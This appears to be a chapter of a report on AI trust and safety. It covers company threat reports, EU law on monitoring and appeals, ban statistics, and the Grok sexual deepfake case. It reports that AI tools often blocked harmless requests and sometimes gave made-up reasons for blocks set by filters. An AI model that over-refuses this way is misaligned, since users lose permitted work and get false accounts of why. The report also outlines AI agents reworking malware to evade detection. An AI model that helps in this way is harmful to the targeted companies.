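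OpenAI has similar staff, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes seven of their cases. In one, a group very likely in Cambodia ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men, advertising on social media to those interested in golf and yachts. A chatbot built on OpenAI's API played a flirtatious receptionist, then the group's staff persuaded the men on the messaging app Telegram to pay for a series of "missions". The staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, and their managers used it for daily reports on each victim. One user seeking tax advice gave his occupation as "scammer". OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer.

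Another group preyed on people who had already lost money to fraud. It invented at least six law firms, impersonated real lawyers and an FBI complaints centre, and offered to recover the victims' money for a fee. The group used ChatGPT to make fake bar association cards, but mostly used it for translation, sometimes asking it to answer in the style of an American lawyer.

In the third case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report included a hashtag, which OpenAI's investigators found in little-seen posts on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot.

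The user's other reports described a much larger programme, which the user called "cyber special operations", with 300 staff in one province and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI matched some of the claims to real activity, including a false announcement of a dissident's death, but couldn't confirm the rest. The reports were apparently official progress updates, and people who write those have a reason to exaggerate.

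ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, which went ahead without it. OpenAI learned about the wider programme because the user returned with an editing request that looked harmless. If the company had banned the account right after the first request, it would have learned much less. Investigators therefore sometimes have a reason to watch an account before closing it, although the user can keep getting help in the meantime. OpenAI doesn't say whether it waited deliberately.

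### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's September report covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involve hacking, surveillance, fraud and weapons, as well as the fake news sites and propaganda offices that led Anthropic to rewrite its rules on deceptive campaigns.

Anthropic's investigators used some evidence from outside Claude when they traced a network of about 70 fake news websites to one Claude account. On 11 September 2025, sites in the network published nearly identical articles on the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. The investigators, who were already looking into influence operations in the region, banned the account and the organisation behind it, and built new detection methods based on how the network behaved.

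Some users also revealed who they were in their conversations. People at three Iranian propaganda institutions used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to access Claude, which is blocked in Iran, but they repeatedly told it their locations, employers and jobs. Anthropic checked these details against public sources before naming the institutions.

In a Malaysian case, the user of a single account built a commercial platform with profiles of voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies and about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Anthropic linked the user to a technology company in Istanbul. Claude refused some of the requests and identified one document as material for political defamation, but the user kept building until Anthropic's internal detections led investigators to the account.

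### How much the AI helped

Anthropic calls the difference AI made to an operation "uplift" and judges it by speed, scale and depth. The clearest examples are in hacking. A Russian espionage group built a system in which AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware, then rebuilt the malware until it was no longer recognised. In a separate case, criminal hackers took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from the systems of over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

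Influence operations seem to have gained less. OpenAI found that a group linked to the Russian propaganda network Rybar had generated seven posts for X with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them online. One had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and another had 57 views on an account with 827. The AI had written both posts, so the difference in views probably came from the accounts.

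The two companies also rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far an operation spreads. Anthropic put the Malaysian platform in category 2 because it used several social networks but showed no sign of reaching real communities. OpenAI put two operations at the low end of category 4 after they placed articles on established news sites in Argentina and in several African countries. Both operations' social media posts had little effect, and the operators did better by getting articles past editors.

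AI helps hackers more than propagandists because it can now do the skilled work that mainly limits hackers, but can't easily supply the audience that propagandists mainly lack. The scams fall in between. ChatGPT let Chinese-speaking managers run Indonesian-speaking staff and let people with poor English pose as American lawyers, but the Indonesian group still had to buy advertisements to find its victims.

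All these judgements are rough because nobody can observe what the same group would have done without AI. The Takaichi campaign comes closest to showing this, since it went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it, but the operators may have used another model. Estimates of how much money scammers took are even less certain. The dating scammers' messages suggest they were taking thousands of dollars a day from hundreds of targets, but OpenAI says it couldn't verify this.

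Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, so readers can't use them to estimate how common any kind of misuse is or whether it is growing. The reports omit groups that nobody caught. Publishing the reports helps companies look vigilant, and a company has little reason to describe a case it handled badly. But the reports do contain some unflattering facts, such as the thefts that AI agents carried out almost alone, and the technical details let other investigators check part of the work.

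### Sharing findings between companies

One company usually sees only part of an operation. OpenAI began one of its February investigations after a lead from Meta, and found a user, probably in Russia, who was writing articles and posts about African politics. Meta banned the Facebook pages that carried the posts, and OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account. The user had also asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini, so they had probably done part of the work with a third company's product.

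Investigators mostly exchange indicators, which are traces such as web domains, server addresses, account names and code repositories. Another company can search its own records for them without seeing anyone's conversations. Anthropic publishes some indicators in its reports and sends others directly to partners. After the Bangladeshi case, it gave indicators to the social networks where the videos had appeared.

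OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) allows more than this. It lets the company share personal data, including information about a user's interactions, with "industry peers" for purposes such as preventing fraud and protecting the public. The policy doesn't state how often this happens or whether OpenAI tells the user. If one company shares a wrong indicator and both act on it, an innocent person could lose access to both services, and an appeal to one wouldn't correct the other's records.

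### What staff can read and how long companies keep it

OpenAI's European policy says that the company monitors "any Content" on its services to prevent misuse. The company normally removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days, and it automatically deletes temporary chats within the same period. But it may keep data longer for safety or legal reasons, and if it bans an account or specific content, it may keep the data with no stated time limit.

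Since it released Fable 5, Anthropic has kept business data for 30 days. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read this data by default. A small group of approved reviewers may open a conversation in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log that they can't alter records each time they do. The system deletes the data after 30 days, except for what it has flagged or what the law requires Anthropic to keep. Even where zero data retention still applies, Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results.

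Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the approach OpenAI took in August with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which software looks for patterns across a customer's interactions, while the customer holds the data or the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The one exception is that the company still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting.

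This design works better than Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards when the customer is the wrongdoer, because OpenAI also receives an alert and can act on it. But OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation to check whether the alert is false, and as the invented example shows, most alerts about a rare harm may be wrong even after two classifiers. The customer can share the conversation to appeal, so a law firm might have to choose between losing access and showing OpenAI a client's documents.

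### What European law requires and limits

No general EU rule requires a chatbot company to do all this screening. Article 8 of the DSA bars authorities from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor the information they store or transmit, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. Authorities can still order a company to act against specific illegal content. A company may also monitor voluntarily, and under Article 7 it doesn't lose its liability protection merely because it searches for illegal content in good faith.

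Other duties push companies towards monitoring without prescribing it. For example, OpenAI could hardly show the Commission that its measures against fraud on ChatGPT work without looking for fraud. The AI Act's Code of Practice expects monitoring after release, but neither it nor the DSA requires a company to scan every conversation. A provider could meet at least part of the Code's requirement by studying samples or topic clusters.

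Data protection law, by contrast, limits how companies can monitor for misuse. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data, including scanning it with a classifier. For safety monitoring, companies commonly rely on their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. Users can object to such processing, as OpenAI's policy acknowledges, but the company may continue if it has compelling grounds, so a fraudster's objection would be unlikely to stop an investigation.

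Detecting misuse while protecting privacy is harder for chatbots than for many other services. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, sex lives and political views, and the GDPR gives such information extra protection. A classifier for suicidal thoughts processes health data almost by definition. Users also discuss other people, who never agreed to have their information processed. If a woman asks for advice about her brother's drinking, the company may store a flagged conversation about him, and he will probably never find out.

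The GDPR also restricts decisions a company makes solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing a free chatbot account may not be significant enough, but losing access to a tool she works with could be for a freelance programmer. She would then have a strong argument that a human should review her case.

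## Warnings, bans and appeals

A company that catches a user breaking its rules can do anything from softening one answer to shutting the person out for good. From mildest to most severe, the main steps are:

- Steering the answer: the model leaves out the unsafe part of what the user asked for and answers the rest cautiously. OpenAI calls this "safe completion".
- Refusing: the model declines the whole request, but the user can rephrase it and try again.
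- Ending the chat: the user can't continue that conversation but keeps the account.
- Disabling a feature: OpenAI can, for example, stop a user from sharing a conversation by link, or remove a user's custom version of ChatGPT (a "GPT") from its store.
- Warning: the company tells the user that they may have broken a rule, and nothing else changes yet.
- Suspending: the user loses access for a limited time.
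- Banning: the company closes the account permanently.
- Blocking new accounts: the company also closes the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening more.

Users may not notice the mildest enforcement steps. Unless told, a user could easily mistake a downgraded answer for the best the model can do. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

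### How companies choose a step

OpenAI says it considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and the user's record when it responds to a violation. It may close an account for uploading child sexual abuse material even if the user has no earlier violations. For lesser violations, a user who ignores automatic warnings and keeps misusing one service can lose access to that service or to the whole account. OpenAI says some warnings set a deadline for fixing the problem, and that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent closure. It doesn't say how many violations lead to permanent closure.

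Businesses that use a model through the API are harder to judge because their users commit most of the violations. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that warnings to these customers depend on thresholds for the entire API account. One pupil's violations on a homework app may therefore not trigger a warning, but violations by many pupils add up against the company that runs the app.

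Companies close some accounts for reasons other than harmful use. Anthropic bans people who sign up from countries it doesn't serve, and OpenAI may disable an account if its owner doesn't complete a required age check. A ban can also cut someone off from months of stored work. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data or delete the account, though it may limit what they can export depending on the violation.

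Stopping banned users from opening new accounts is probably the hardest step to enforce, since a new email address is free. The attacker in the 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, for example, had opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first.

### What users learn when a tool blocks them

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied enforcement from the user's side in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*. They first read the policies of 14 American tools that generate text or images: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI, Perplexity, You.com, xAI, NovelAI, Midjourney, Firefly, DreamStudio, Craiyon and CivitAI. They saved 51 web pages in late 2024 and found relevant rules on 44 of them. Most tools had no single page listing everything they prohibited.

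The policies covered prohibited conduct in much more detail than users' options if the company makes a mistake.

| What the policy includes | Tools, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Ban on getting around the tool's restrictions | 14 |
| Disclaimer of responsibility for the output | 13 |
| Users' liability for what they enter and generate | 12 |
| Use of automated detection | 7 |
| Use of human review | 5 |
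| A way to report harmful output, apart from copyright complaints | 5 |
| A clear way to appeal without going to court | 5 |
| Warnings to users whose prompts break the rules | 3 |

Most of the appeals processes covered only account restrictions, so users usually could not appeal a blocked prompt or picture. DreamStudio, an image generator, told users who were unhappy with a blurred image that they could "always try again with a different prompt".

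For the second part of the study, the researchers searched seven Reddit forums in October 2024 for words such as "ban", "filter" and "appeal". The forums covered six of the tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot's image generator, Gemini, Midjourney and Perplexity. The search found 5,185 posts, and the researchers kept the 1,123 that discussed moderation in general or in creative work such as stories and pictures. From these, they analysed a random sample of 130 posts with 3,839 comments. At least two researchers read each post.

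The posts suggested that all six tools generally blocked clearly malicious requests, such as those for pornography, scams or hate speech, which some users welcomed. But users of all six also complained that the tools ignored context, for instance by treating a battle in a fantasy story as a violent threat. Users of five tools reported blocks on harmless requests. One tool blocked a request for a "headshot", meaning a portrait, apparently because the filter treated the word as a reference to a gunshot. Users of five tools found enforcement inconsistent. One user got a picture of Nightwing and Starfire getting married, but the filter blocked the same request for Batman and Catwoman.

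Users of five tools had problems with unexplained blocks. They often got only a generic notice or a sentence such as "I can't assist with that request". Asking the chatbot for the reason could mislead them, because a separate filter may have made the decision, leaving the model to make up an explanation. ChatGPT instead told one user that it didn't know why a filter had blocked one of their four pencil sketches of foxes.

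Users of three tools complained that the published rules were too vague to follow. One Midjourney user read the rule on nudity and still couldn't tell whether it allowed a bare male chest. Users also complained about appeals for three tools. OpenAI took five months to restore the account of a user it had banned over image prompts, and a Midjourney user who appealed received only a message that "our AI moderator" thought the prompt probably broke the rules. Some people stopped trying, including one who gave up using ChatGPT's image generator after too many warnings "for nothing".

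These findings show what can go wrong, but not how often. "Five tools" means that at least one person in the sample, and possibly hundreds, had the complaint about each tool. People are more likely to post about a ban than about ordinary use, and the researchers couldn't check the posters' claims against company records. ChatGPT dominated the discussion, while the search found only seven relevant posts about Perplexity. The researchers read the US versions of the policies, so the study can't show whether European users get better explanations.

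The policies are also now two years old. OpenAI's current help page describes how to appeal against warnings, suspensions and closures, but offers no similar route for someone who thinks ChatGPT should have answered a question.

### What the DSA adds for European users

The DSA has five duties that deal directly with reports, explanations and appeals. Which of these duties a company has depends on the kind of service it provides. A hosting service stores material its users provide. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads that material to the public at a user's request. *Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm VdA, sets out the two groups of duties separately.

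| Article | What the company must do | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 16, notice and action | Let anyone report illegal content, and decide on each report | Hosting services, including platforms |
| 17, statement of reasons | Explain restrictions to the users they affect | Hosting services, including platforms |
| 20, internal complaints | Let users challenge decisions free of charge | Online platforms |
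| 21, outside dispute settlement | Engage with an independent body that the user chooses | Online platforms |
| 23, misuse | Suspend people who repeatedly abuse the service or its complaints system | Online platforms |

Under Article 16, a person who reports content must normally explain why it is illegal and say exactly where it is. This works well for a shared ChatGPT conversation, which strangers can read at its own web address, but poorly for a private chat, where the only person who could report the content is usually the one who asked for it.

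Article 17 covers removing or hiding a user's content, cutting off payments, and suspending or closing an account. Its text, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, says the company must give the user a "clear and specific" explanation, so "You violated our policies" alone would not be enough. The explanation must include the facts the company relied on, the law or term of service it applied, whether software was involved, and how the user can object.

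Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain about such a decision. The person who reported the content can also complain if the company declined to act. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the company can't leave the decision entirely to software. Midjourney seems likely to count as a platform because its users publish their pictures to one another. If it does, it could not lawfully let its "AI moderator" alone settle a European user's complaint.

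A user who is still unhappy can go to an independent body certified by a national regulator under Article 21. The service is free or nearly free for the user, and the company must normally take part in good faith, but the body's decision doesn't bind either side. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received nearly 10,000 disputes about social media between November 2024 and August 2025, although only about a third fell within its scope.

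Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently provide "manifestly illegal content", after a warning and for a reasonable period. Platforms must consider the number of violations, their share of everything the user posted, their severity and, where possible, the user's intent. They must also temporarily stop processing reports and complaints from people who frequently submit baseless ones. OpenAI likewise warns that it may act against "manifestly unfounded notices".

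### A custom chatbot and a private chat

Suppose a woman in Lyon publishes a custom version of ChatGPT that identifies wild mushrooms, and OpenAI removes it from the store because some of her instructions are dangerous. The store shows her work to the public, so it probably counts as an online platform. OpenAI would have to explain the removal and consider her complaint, and she could then take the dispute to an outside body.

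If she asks about the same mushrooms in a private chat and ChatGPT refuses to answer, she probably has none of these rights. OpenAI has declined to give her something new without removing anything she provided, and none of the five articles clearly covers that.

If OpenAI bans a user over her private chats, it probably has to give her a statement of reasons under Article 17, because it stores her prompts and so probably counts as hosting them. Her right to complain under Article 20 is less certain, because her prompts were never public. She could argue that the ban also shuts her out of the store, which is a platform, but OpenAI could answer that its decision had nothing to do with the store.

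ChatGPT's designation as a very large online search engine doesn't settle whether its users have the right to complain or take a dispute to an outside body, because those rights belong to users of platforms.

### What OpenAI reports under the DSA

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, from the company's Irish subsidiary, covers five services: ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. OpenAI therefore reports on all of ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic reports on only part of Claude.ai.

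OpenAI received no DSA orders from EU governments in 2025, either to act against illegal content or to provide information. All the moderation in its report therefore began with an outside notice or with OpenAI's own checks. The figures are in separate spreadsheets that follow a European Commission template, and the letter explains how to read them but gives no totals. The spreadsheets sort OpenAI's own actions by type of violation, detection method and restriction imposed. The DSA also requires platforms to report how many complaints they received, what they decided, how long this took and how often they reversed a decision.

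Some of OpenAI's counting choices make the figures hard to interpret. Most importantly, it counts warnings as suspensions of the service, although OpenAI states on its own help page that a warning does not by itself mean a suspension. A total of 1,000 suspensions could mean that 1,000 people lost access, or that 990 got a warning and 10 lost access. The template may have had no better place for warnings, but a reader who opens only the spreadsheet would overestimate how many people lost access.

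OpenAI counts each action separately, so removing one item and closing its owner's account counts as two. Its typical response time for a category is the median of the subcategories' medians, not weighted by the number of reports. For example, a category might have two subcategories with ten reports each and median times of one hour and two hours, and a third with 10,000 reports and a median of 100 hours. The published figure would be two hours, although about half of all the reports took 100 hours or more.

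Outside these files, OpenAI publishes little about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page shows headline numbers for government data requests and child safety reports, but none for closed accounts or successful appeals.

### Anthropic's bans and reversals

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals every six months, so appeals can be tracked over time. The series begins with figures for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). The percentages are calculated from the company's rounded numbers.

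| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic gives no reason for either increase. Its software may have become quicker to ban people, or its reviewers more willing to admit mistakes. The company may also be counting more kinds of bans. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described bans as a response to violations of its usage policy, but since January 2026 the description has also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. This might help explain why reversals rose faster than bans, because a mistake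 about someone's location is probably easier to correct than a mistake about what they meant by a prompt.

Only about 3.5 users appealed for every 100 bans, so the 11% doesn't measure the share of all bans that were wrong. Many of those who didn't appeal were presumably spammers who just opened another account, but some may have been innocent people who found it easier to switch to another chatbot. Even a good classifier wrongly flags many harmless users when violations are rare, so Anthropic probably issued more wrongful bans than the 42,000 it reversed.

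### Users who say they were wrongly banned

Individual complaints give some idea of what a wrongful ban is like, although nobody outside the companies can verify them. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a computer science student described losing a ChatGPT account on 5 June 2026, along with notes and conversations needed for study. The student said OpenAI had restored other accounts banned at about the same time and told their owners it had "incorrectly deactivated" them. The student had appealed for days without a reply.

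Other users received replies that didn't help them. A developer in Kazakhstan wrote in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* that OpenAI rejected an appeal in less than a day, refused to consider another, and never named the violation. In *Account Deactivated*, a user quoted a message in which OpenAI upheld its decision "to issue a warning", although it had closed the account. If the quotation is accurate, the reviewer may not have known which decision the appeal was about.

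A ban can also affect people who did nothing wrong. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, by alpinisme, describes how about 70 people at an agricultural technology company woke up to find their Claude accounts suspended. Each got an email that seemed to accuse them personally, and they learned only by talking on Slack that Anthropic had suspended the whole company. Anthropic's help page now says that people whose own accounts are in good standing will see which organisation is on hold and can request a review. It also says that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch.

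### How much a company should explain

Users need a fuller explanation because they can't contest an accusation without knowing what it is, and a reviewer learns little from an appeal that says only "I did nothing wrong". With one, the developer in Kazakhstan might have cleared things up in a sentence, or learned that a stolen API key was to blame. A user who knows which rule they broke can also avoid breaking it again. Gao and colleagues want companies to say at which stage they blocked a request and which rule it may have broken, and to publish the list of any particular words their tools block.

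Companies worry that people who abuse the service will learn from explanations, as they also worry about publishing their internal guidelines. A scammer who finds out that the word "invoice" triggered the filter will write "bill" in the next message. If an explanation mentions linked payment cards, a propaganda group will know to buy new ones. Notifying a group promptly can also alert it while investigators are still watching it.

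This concern is strongest for signals that users can't discover for themselves, such as how a company connects accounts. It is weaker for blocked words and prompts, because anyone can test a filter by changing one word at a time. A ChatGPT user in Gao and colleagues' sample complained of having to do this up to ten times for one message. A scammer with 30 accounts risks less by doing this than a student who is afraid of losing their only account. Secrecy about blocked words therefore probably hurts honest users more than dishonest ones, and publishing the list that Gao and colleagues ask for would do limited harm. Filters for weapons are an exception, because even a small hint could be dangerous.

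When the company bans a user, it could name the rule, identify the conversation or upload that broke it, and say whether a person had looked at it, without revealing the classifier's score or how the company linked the accounts. Article 17 allows this, since it requires an explanation only as precise as "reasonably possible under the given circumstances". Such a notice would tell a scammer almost nothing new, because scammers usually know what they did.

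## Sexual abuse imagery of children and intimate images made without consent

US law requires a company that finds sexual abuse material involving a child to report it to NCMEC, the national clearing house. A company that finds a scammer can usually ban the account and do nothing more. The reporting duty is the firmest legal duty in trust and safety, mainly because possessing a sexual image of a child is a crime in most countries and a reviewer rarely has to guess what the user wanted it for. Violent text is harder to judge because it may be a novelist's dialogue. In the UK, the crime of possessing sexual images of children covers them "whether they have been created artificially or not", according to Ofcom (2026).

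Intimate images of adults are harder to judge. The same picture can be legal or illegal depending on whether the person in it agreed, and nobody can tell that from the picture. The laws on these images are newer, and most deal with sharing.

### From an upload to a report

The first step is usually hash matching, in which software compares image fingerprints called hashes. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so companies also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone shrinks or recompresses a picture. The company decides how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser setting catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

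NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash to the list they share with companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. At the end of 2025 the list had more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it.

Hash matching can't find new material, and a generator's output is normally new. A company that offers image generation therefore also needs classifiers for prompts and finished pictures. These classifiers have to detect whether a person looks under 18 and whether the picture is sexual, and a human reviewer should check the doubtful cases.

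Human review also affects whether police need a warrant to open a reported file. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that investigators should have got a warrant before opening files that Google had reported based on a hash match, because no Google employee had looked at them.

A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2258A, requires providers to report apparent abuse material to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after they actually learn of it. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which someone contacts a child for sexual purposes. A large provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. Providers must preserve the contents of a report for a year so that the evidence still exists when the police reach the case. The statute largely lets providers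 decide which details about the user to include.

The statute also says that providers don't have to monitor users or search for this material. One reason is the US Constitution's limit on government searches. If Congress ordered companies to search, courts might treat them as agents of the government and exclude the evidence they found. An EU proposal would require platforms to detect and report abuse material, but it was still pending in June 2026, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers broaden definition of child sexual abuse crimes* (2026).

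A company that never scans can comply with US law while reporting almost nothing, so a low number of reports may be a worse sign than a high one.

### What the report counts measure

OpenAI made 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026. The table compares this with the same period in 2024 and 2025. The 2024 figures come from TechStory.

| Period | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
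|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

OpenAI's reports rose 79-fold between 2024 and 2025, but the pieces of content reported rose only 23-fold. The company apparently switched from putting several files in each report to filing about one report per file, which alone would have more than tripled the number of reports.

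The 69% rise from 2025 to 2026 needs another explanation. ChatGPT gained many users, so people probably uploaded more illegal images. OpenAI may also have become better at finding them. Duplicates could explain part of the rise too, because OpenAI may report the same user or file more than once, and it counts the supplements it sends on the worst cases as separate reports. Across all companies, only 48% of the images NCMEC received in 2025 were unique. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to publish how many different users it reported and how many files came from users rather than from its own models.

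Hash matching produced 84% of Anthropic's reports in the first half of 2026. Those reports concerned copies of catalogued images that people had uploaded, so they don't show that Claude produced anything illegal.

National totals for "AI-related" reports are even easier to misread. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. NCMEC sorts the rest as follows:

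| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A user engaging with or altering an abuse file through an AI tool, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000+ |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to classify | 133,000+ |
| A user uploading a file and adding prompts to try to generate abuse material | 30,000+ |
| Abuse material in training data, from companies other than Amazon | 12,000+ |
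| A user generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as sexual chats | 3,000+ |

Only the roughly 7,000 reports in the fifth row clearly involve finished AI-made images. The true number is probably higher, because the unclassified reports may include more such images, but it is far below 1.5 million.

### Amazon's million false alarms

Amazon scanned billions of files from the public web before using them to train its models, and reported suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline. The totals alarmed people when they began to appear in 2025, because many readers thought the reports were about AI-made images. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that they were hash matches in training data. The Star's version of the story, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), quotes the CyberTipline's director, Fallon McNulty, calling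 the volume "really an outlier". In *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, Techdirt calculated that nearly 80% of the "generative AI" reports from the first half of 2025 involved no AI-made abuse material.

That correction was also wrong. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, had described all of Amazon's reports as flagging known images of real victims. But when people at Amazon checked the 1,098,047 matches, they found that only 4,376 were abuse material. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

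Amazon doesn't explain the errors in detail, but a slightly loose setting for perceptual hashes could produce them. At least a billion files were scanned, so a million false matches is an error rate of about one in a thousand at most. Illegal images were so rare in the data that false matches far outnumbered them even at this rate.

These false reports were about web pages, so they did not accuse any particular user. A similar error on a chatbot could send an innocent person's name to the police, which is a strong reason to look at a match before reporting it.

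### What police can do with a report

A report helps the police most if it contains the image, details about the user and a possible location. NCMEC says more than 10% of industry reports in 2025 lacked enough information to work out where the offence happened. It names 12 companies whose reports lacked this information more than half the time, including Amazon's AI division, xAI, the image-tool company Invoke AI and Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. By early 2026, NCMEC had seen significant improvement from Amazon and xAI.

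The statute requires companies to report but lets them leave these details out. NCMEC can still press them to include more, as it did by publishing the names.

### Testing a model without making the images

Before release, a developer would like to know whether its image model can produce child sexual abuse material, and the obvious test is to prompt the model for it. If the model produces such an image, the tester has made illegal material and the company possesses it. A good motive is not a general defence in the US or Britain, so developers face a legal risk in running the most informative test.

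They can partly work around this. A chatbot developer can check how the model answers written requests, as Anthropic does in its policy tests. An image developer can remove abuse material from the training data, and can test separately whether the model makes sexual pictures of adults and ordinary pictures of children. A model that does both may be able to combine them. These indirect tests are weaker than direct ones, so Amazon's statement that it isn't aware of its models ever generating such material offers only limited reassurance.

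In November 2025 the British government proposed an exemption in an amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act. The exemption would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models under safeguards. This is narrower than a general research exemption because developers can't authorise themselves.

The AI Act's new ban on systems that generate child abuse material does not apply where an EU member state's law provides a "without right" defence, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Prohibited AI Practices*. "Without right" is a term from EU criminal law that lets countries protect, for example, scientific work. A company that tests the same model in two member states may therefore need to check the criminal law of both.

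### The Grok case

Grok's failure in the winter of 2025–26 was obvious enough to find without forbidden tests. X users could publicly ask Grok to alter photos of real people, and with a few words they had it undress women and children or put them in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child abuse images at at least 23,000. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that figure from a sample of Grok's output, so it is less certain than a count.

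X first put the responsibility on users. In early January, its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X then limited Grok's image tool on X to paying subscribers, and in mid-January said it had stopped Grok on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Ofcom called the measures a "welcome development" on 15 January but kept its investigation open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

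Several authorities had become involved by then or did so soon after:

- Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. In February it announced that its researchers would test Grok on X with their own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.
- The European Commission opened its case under the DSA on 26 January.
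- Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began investigating both X and xAI on 3 February. Ofcom says that this inquiry covers how they developed Grok as well as how they ran it, including whether they used personal data lawfully.
- French prosecutors added the images to a criminal investigation of X and searched its Paris offices in February.

Neither Ofcom nor the Commission has reached a decision yet. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, says the regulator has narrowed its case to illegal content. Ofcom had also identified that accounts without an age check could, in some circumstances, open pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case without making a finding. If Ofcom thinks X broke the law on illegal content, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before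 making a final decision. The Commission's case was still open in early December, according to Vergnolle.

In late 2025, before the Grok case began, the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA for other breaches, and in July 2026 it accepted X's remedies for those breaches, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

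### Did the existing duties cover Grok?

The DSA required X to assess the risks of its service and related systems. Vergnolle finds that Grok comes in three variants and argues that it is either part of X or a related system. X did not mention Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and in one of them it rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when an outside estimate put Grok's audience at more than 80 million a month.

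X may still argue that Grok was a separate company's product, but that argument looks weak because Grok answered in X's own threads. However, a company that writes its own risk assessment makes the first decision about what to leave out. The Commission can correct that decision only afterwards, which in this case has taken more than ten months.

British law covered X in much the same way. Under the Online Safety Act, X had to assess the risk of illegal images, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering them, and remove them quickly once it knew about them. The standalone Grok app was mostly outside those duties because of the Act's gap for one-to-one chatbots. Ofcom says the Act requires age checks if the app makes pornographic pictures, but these checks don't protect the women depicted.

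Criminal law filled part of the gap on 6 February 2026, when it became an offence in Britain to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. The offence therefore covers people who prompt an AI product for such an image. Ofcom has also continued to press platforms, warning them in September 2026 that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

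### The Take It Down Act

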